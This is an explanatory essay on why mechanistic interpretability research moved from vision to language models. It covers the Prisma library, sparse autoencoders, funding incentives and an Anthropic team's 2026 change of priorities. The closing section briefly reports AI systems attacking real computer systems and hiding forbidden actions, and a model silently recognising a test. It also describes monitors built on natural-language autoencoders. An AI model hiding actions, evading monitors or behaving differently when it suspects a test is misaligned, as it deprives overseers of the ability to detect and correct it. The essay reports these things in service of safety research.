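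According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, mechanistic interpretability researchers replied that their detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe grant this for the work on induction heads, which explained how two attention heads cooperate, whereas earlier studies had described what individual heads do. That work also excited NLP researchers. During a 2023 panel at BlackboxNLP, Nanda conceded that his community had begun submitting work to general machine-learning conferences but not to the specialised language venues that shared its aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the ACL's rules on preprints, which no longer apply, had discouraged submissions.

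Both authors had published in the older NLP field, and they quote its complaints at much greater length than the replies. But their main charge, that the newcomers overlooked relevant work, is hard to dispute because it rests on papers whose publication dates anyone can check.

When the Circuits group moved to language models, many people were already doing this kind of research there, but few others were doing it on image models. The group's departure therefore probably made more difference to the study of image models than the arrival of an equally small group would normally make to the study of language models.

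### Vision research with tools from language

Some researchers kept working on images, including Sonia Joseph, a doctoral candidate at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila who also works at Meta. In 2024 Joseph presented an early version of Prisma, a software library for studying vision transformers, along with a list of open problems ranging from easy exercises to advanced investigations.

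The early results show a technique from language models working on images. A vision transformer has a position for each patch of an image and one more, the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image. The model's last step turns that token into a single label. Joseph applied this step to every patch as well. In a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet, the model labelled the cat's patches as a cat and the toilet's as a toilet, even though it was trained with only one label per image. Joseph also changed the model's answer from "tabby cat" to "Border collie" by using activation patching on a single attention head. These were selected examples, but a beginner could repeat them in a notebook.

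*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger version of the library. It can load more than 75 image and video transformers and comes with more than 80 trained sparse autoencoders and similar networks. It also includes toy vision transformers with one to four layers, much like the small language models that Elhage and colleagues studied. The library keeps TransformerLens's naming system so that researchers can move easily between language and vision.

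Prisma focuses mainly on transformers rather than InceptionV1, and its main techniques come from language research rather than the Circuits thread. The field had moved from images to text and from convolutional networks to transformers at about the same time. Joseph and colleagues returned to images but continued to study transformers.

The borrowed techniques needed some adjustment. Joseph and colleagues found that their autoencoders used 500 or more features for each patch of an image, compared with 12 to 74 for each token in GPT-2 Small, a language model. Forcing an autoencoder to use only 64 or 128 features made some of those features respond to unrelated things. An autoencoder for another image model used 122,631 features for a single CLS token, yet other researchers had still used it to steer an image generator.

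Part of the difference may come from how each model divides its input. CLIP's image transformer splits an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 can process 1,024 tokens at once. A whole image therefore has roughly 25,000 active features and a full-length text has between 12,000 and 76,000, so the totals are similar. But this comparison assumes that an image holds about as much information as a thousand tokens, which nobody has established. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may be denser than text, or that training methods designed for language don't suit images.

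Replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes the model worse, as Bushnaq had complained. But Joseph and colleagues found that doing this in some layers of CLIP made the model slightly better at its task. They suspect that the autoencoder removes noise but say the cause is unclear.

They presented Prisma at a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision, held at CVPR, the main vision conference in Saphra's count. Joseph lists three other papers of their own from the same workshop. Nanda co-wrote one of them, which is about how models that handle both images and text retrieve knowledge and also appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop shows that the vision community was organised enough to hold its own meetings, though a publication list like this can't show how large that community is.

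Several studies listed on Sonia Joseph's publications page at Mila deal with practical failures. Joseph and others suppressed selected autoencoder features in CLIP and reported the best defence so far against attacks that use written text, like the "iPod" note on the apple. In another study, researchers examined an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. When a villager in brown clothes stood still under green leaves, the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk and punched it to death.

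More recent work on the same page is about V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2, two models that learn from video and could help robots predict how objects will move. The researchers could read speed and acceleration from the early layers, but the direction of movement became readable only partway through, at a sharp transition. The models represented direction as a circle, like the points of a compass, spread over many features, so the researchers had to adjust a group of features together to change it. A technique that looks for one feature per concept would have trouble finding direction, even if it works well for many concepts in text.

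### Did missing tools hold vision back?

Joseph and colleagues attribute vision's slower progress partly to a lack of software and trained weights. The missing weights were presumably those of autoencoders, because Prisma loads most of its image models from collections that were already public. For each layer of CLIP's base model, Joseph and colleagues trained an autoencoder that expands 768 numbers into 49,152 features, and they tried learning rates across four orders of magnitude. Students who can download these autoencoders save a great deal of time and computing power.

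The availability of tools does not explain why the shift from vision to language began. In early 2021, vision researchers had Lucid, its PyTorch version Lucent, and Microscope's ready-made visualizations, while TransformerLens did not exist until 2022. The Circuits researchers gave up better tools when they left vision, and had to build new ones for language models.

The claim is more plausible for the years after 2022, when language had overtaken vision in research tools. By 2025, according to Joseph and colleagues, language researchers had several well-supported libraries and sets of trained autoencoders, while vision researchers had no open-source toolkit for mechanistic work besides their own. But the lack of vision tools was partly a result of the shift, because people who use a library every day tend to repair and extend it. Lucid stopped working after its users had begun to lose interest.

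Besides good software, vision researchers may also have lacked suitable ways to alter images. Rudman's *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability* attributes slow progress on understanding models that combine images and language to this lack. To find out which part of a language model handles a name, a researcher can compare two sentences that differ only in that name. Changing only one thing in a photograph is harder. Covering an object with a grey square, for example, also creates new edges and hides part of the background.

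Rudman's remedies include a dataset of pictures in which a familiar object has the wrong colour, size or texture, such as a purple banana. Rudman and colleagues used these pictures to find a mechanism that controls whether a model reports the banana's colour in the picture or the colour it has learned that bananas usually have. Researchers can run such an experiment with a library like Prisma, but they still have to design the pictures.

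Vision research also continued without Prisma, including studies by Ghiasi and colleagues in 2022 and Gorton in 2024. Missing tools probably kept some newcomers away and slowed down those who stayed, but they can't have caused the field's turn towards language. Testing the claim properly would require counting vision studies before and after Prisma's release and comparing them with language studies over the same period.

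### Whether researchers should return to vision

In 2024, Joseph argued for more vision work because leading AI systems were starting to handle images and video as well as text, so safety researchers would have to understand those abilities too. Sceptics doubted that this was urgent. They pointed out that mechanistic interpretability had not yet proved useful for any task, and thought that if researchers could make it work for language, they would probably need only modest changes to apply it to images. On this view, spreading to other domains early was like studying how to build fusion power stations in many countries before anyone had built one that worked. The sceptics still thought some vision work was a reasonable side bet.

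Lessons that also apply to language may be easier to learn from images. An image generator can do impressive things and still be far smaller than a language model of comparable ability, so there is less to explain. Researchers can also create image tasks with known correct answers, such as compressing a picture and rebuilding it, where the output should match the original. By contrast, nobody knows exactly what probability a perfect language model would give to each possible next word.

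Studying images may also correct a bias in language research. People have names for most of what they discuss in text, so researchers tend to look for familiar concepts inside a language model and treat anything else as noise. An image generator must represent subtle properties of light and form that most people have never named. If language models also rely on unnamed concepts, researchers might learn how to study those concepts by working with images first.

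Joseph went further and argued that language could be the special case, because people divided the world into words before any model was trained on text. Future systems might learn from sensors that measure things people can't perceive. This is a reason to expect that methods developed for text may fail on other kinds of data, though it isn't evidence that they do.

Later results partly support both sides. Sparse autoencoders developed for language models also worked on vision models, as the sceptics expected, although they needed many more active features per patch. Work on vision has also informed work on language. Cammarata calls the redesigned InceptionV1 "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". It was small enough to retrain at many sizes, which would have been far more expensive with a modern language model, and the results have been used to argue for studying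 neurons in language models too.

Cammarata's idea of recursive generalization also came from vision. It first appeared in the 2021 study of CLIP, in a subsection that Cammarata now calls forgotten. Researchers had turned to language and had little reason to follow up a side remark about an image model, so a potentially useful idea went unused for about five years. This is only one example, and other researchers still dispute how far the conclusions apply to language models. But it is the best evidence so far that studying images can help people understand text models, a possibility the sceptics had not ruled out.

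The sceptics make a stronger case against treating vision as an emergency than for leaving image and video models alone, because someone still has to check that a method carries over to those models. For example, a simple version of a method would not carry over to the compass-like representation of direction.

### Why the field chose language

The growing abilities of language models best explain when the shift began. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Saphra and Wiegreffe write that many researchers changed subject as excitement about such models grew. Elhage and colleagues gave a related reason in the first transformer paper, in a passage that testingthewaters quotes in full. They wrote that more people were using language models, and that users and even developers kept discovering unknown abilities, some of them harmful, years after training. An image classifier with a fixed list of labels can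 make surprising mistakes, but it can't reveal a new ability such as writing code. This difference fits Olah's reasons for moving to large models and explains why people worried about catastrophic risks entered the field through language.

The power and popularity of language models only partly explain the shift, because image and video generators later became powerful and popular too, yet drew less attention from mechanistic interpretability researchers. By then, other incentives favoured work on language.

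Charities connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability. A training programme called MATS became a major route into the field for people without a background in machine learning, and student societies at elite universities discussed the subject over free meals. Saphra and Wiegreffe think these opportunities also persuaded many NLP researchers to call their existing work "mechanistic". This relabelling would raise the number of papers called "mechanistic" without moving any researchers from vision to language.

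Funding mostly explains why the shift lasted and grew. Funders who feared the most capable AI systems had an obvious reason to prefer research on language models, although their grants were for understanding AI systems and could also cover studies of image models. A student looking for a supervisor or a job would have noticed this preference, whatever the scientific merits of studying vision models.

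Researchers also followed one another. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Anthropic's work often sets the direction for the rest of the field. When the company published its results on sparse autoencoders in 2023, for example, many follow-up papers appeared. The few people who moved in 2021 therefore had more influence than their number suggests, because many other researchers took their examples from a company that studied only language models.

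Hooker's "hardware lottery", the idea that a line of research can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, helps to explain this later period. Graphics processors can run both image and language models, so hardware gave neither a clear advantage. The lottery would have favoured vision in 2021, but after 2022 the available software favoured language. A newcomer could follow a tutorial, load a language model into TransformerLens and have a result the same day. Each new study gave others more code and examples to build on, which made language the easiest place to start, even for questions that might have been studied just as well in image models.

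The abilities and risks of language models therefore seem to have started the shift, while money, imitation and better software kept it going. All of these explanations could be true even if the vision tools had not failed.

### Anthropic's change of priorities in 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team later changed direction again, and this time it published its reasons. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team had long tried to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts and working out how the parts interact. This was essentially the aim of the Circuits thread applied to language models. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

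Some of the reasons were practical. Developers can often catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. But newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so this check may become less reliable. Lindsey gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what was happening inside a model during these incidents, and they couldn't wait for a complete theory of how it works.

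The other reason was technical. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, whereas translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language was proving more manageable. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had described one way to do this in May:

1. Researchers make two copies of the language model they want to study.
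2. They record the model's internal activity at some point in a text. The first copy receives this activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description in words.
3. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the original numbers.
4. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is accurate, so the description has to contain useful information about the activity.

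A sparse autoencoder also compresses activity and rebuilds it, but its compressed form is a list of features that someone must interpret, while this method's is already a sentence. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test but didn't mention this in its output. The training doesn't directly require descriptions to be true or even readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. Anthropic now bases some of its monitors on such tools, though Lindsey writes that they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

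A Google DeepMind team had made a similar change a year before Anthropic. Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that they were moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems where they could measure practical progress.

These changes differ from the move of 2021 because technical difficulty was among the stated reasons and a promising alternative was already in use. In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap, also at Anthropic, published evidence that single neurons were more useful than many people had thought, so the older approach had not simply failed. The team was changing which questions it wanted to answer first, and for an investigation, a quick, imperfect description of a model's thoughts was more useful than a precise account of one small circuit.

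The new approach is also harder to apply to older image models. It relies on copies of the model that can describe their own activity in words, but InceptionV1 can only choose a label. Researchers could train a separate language model to describe InceptionV1's activity, but it would have to learn from scratch what that activity means.
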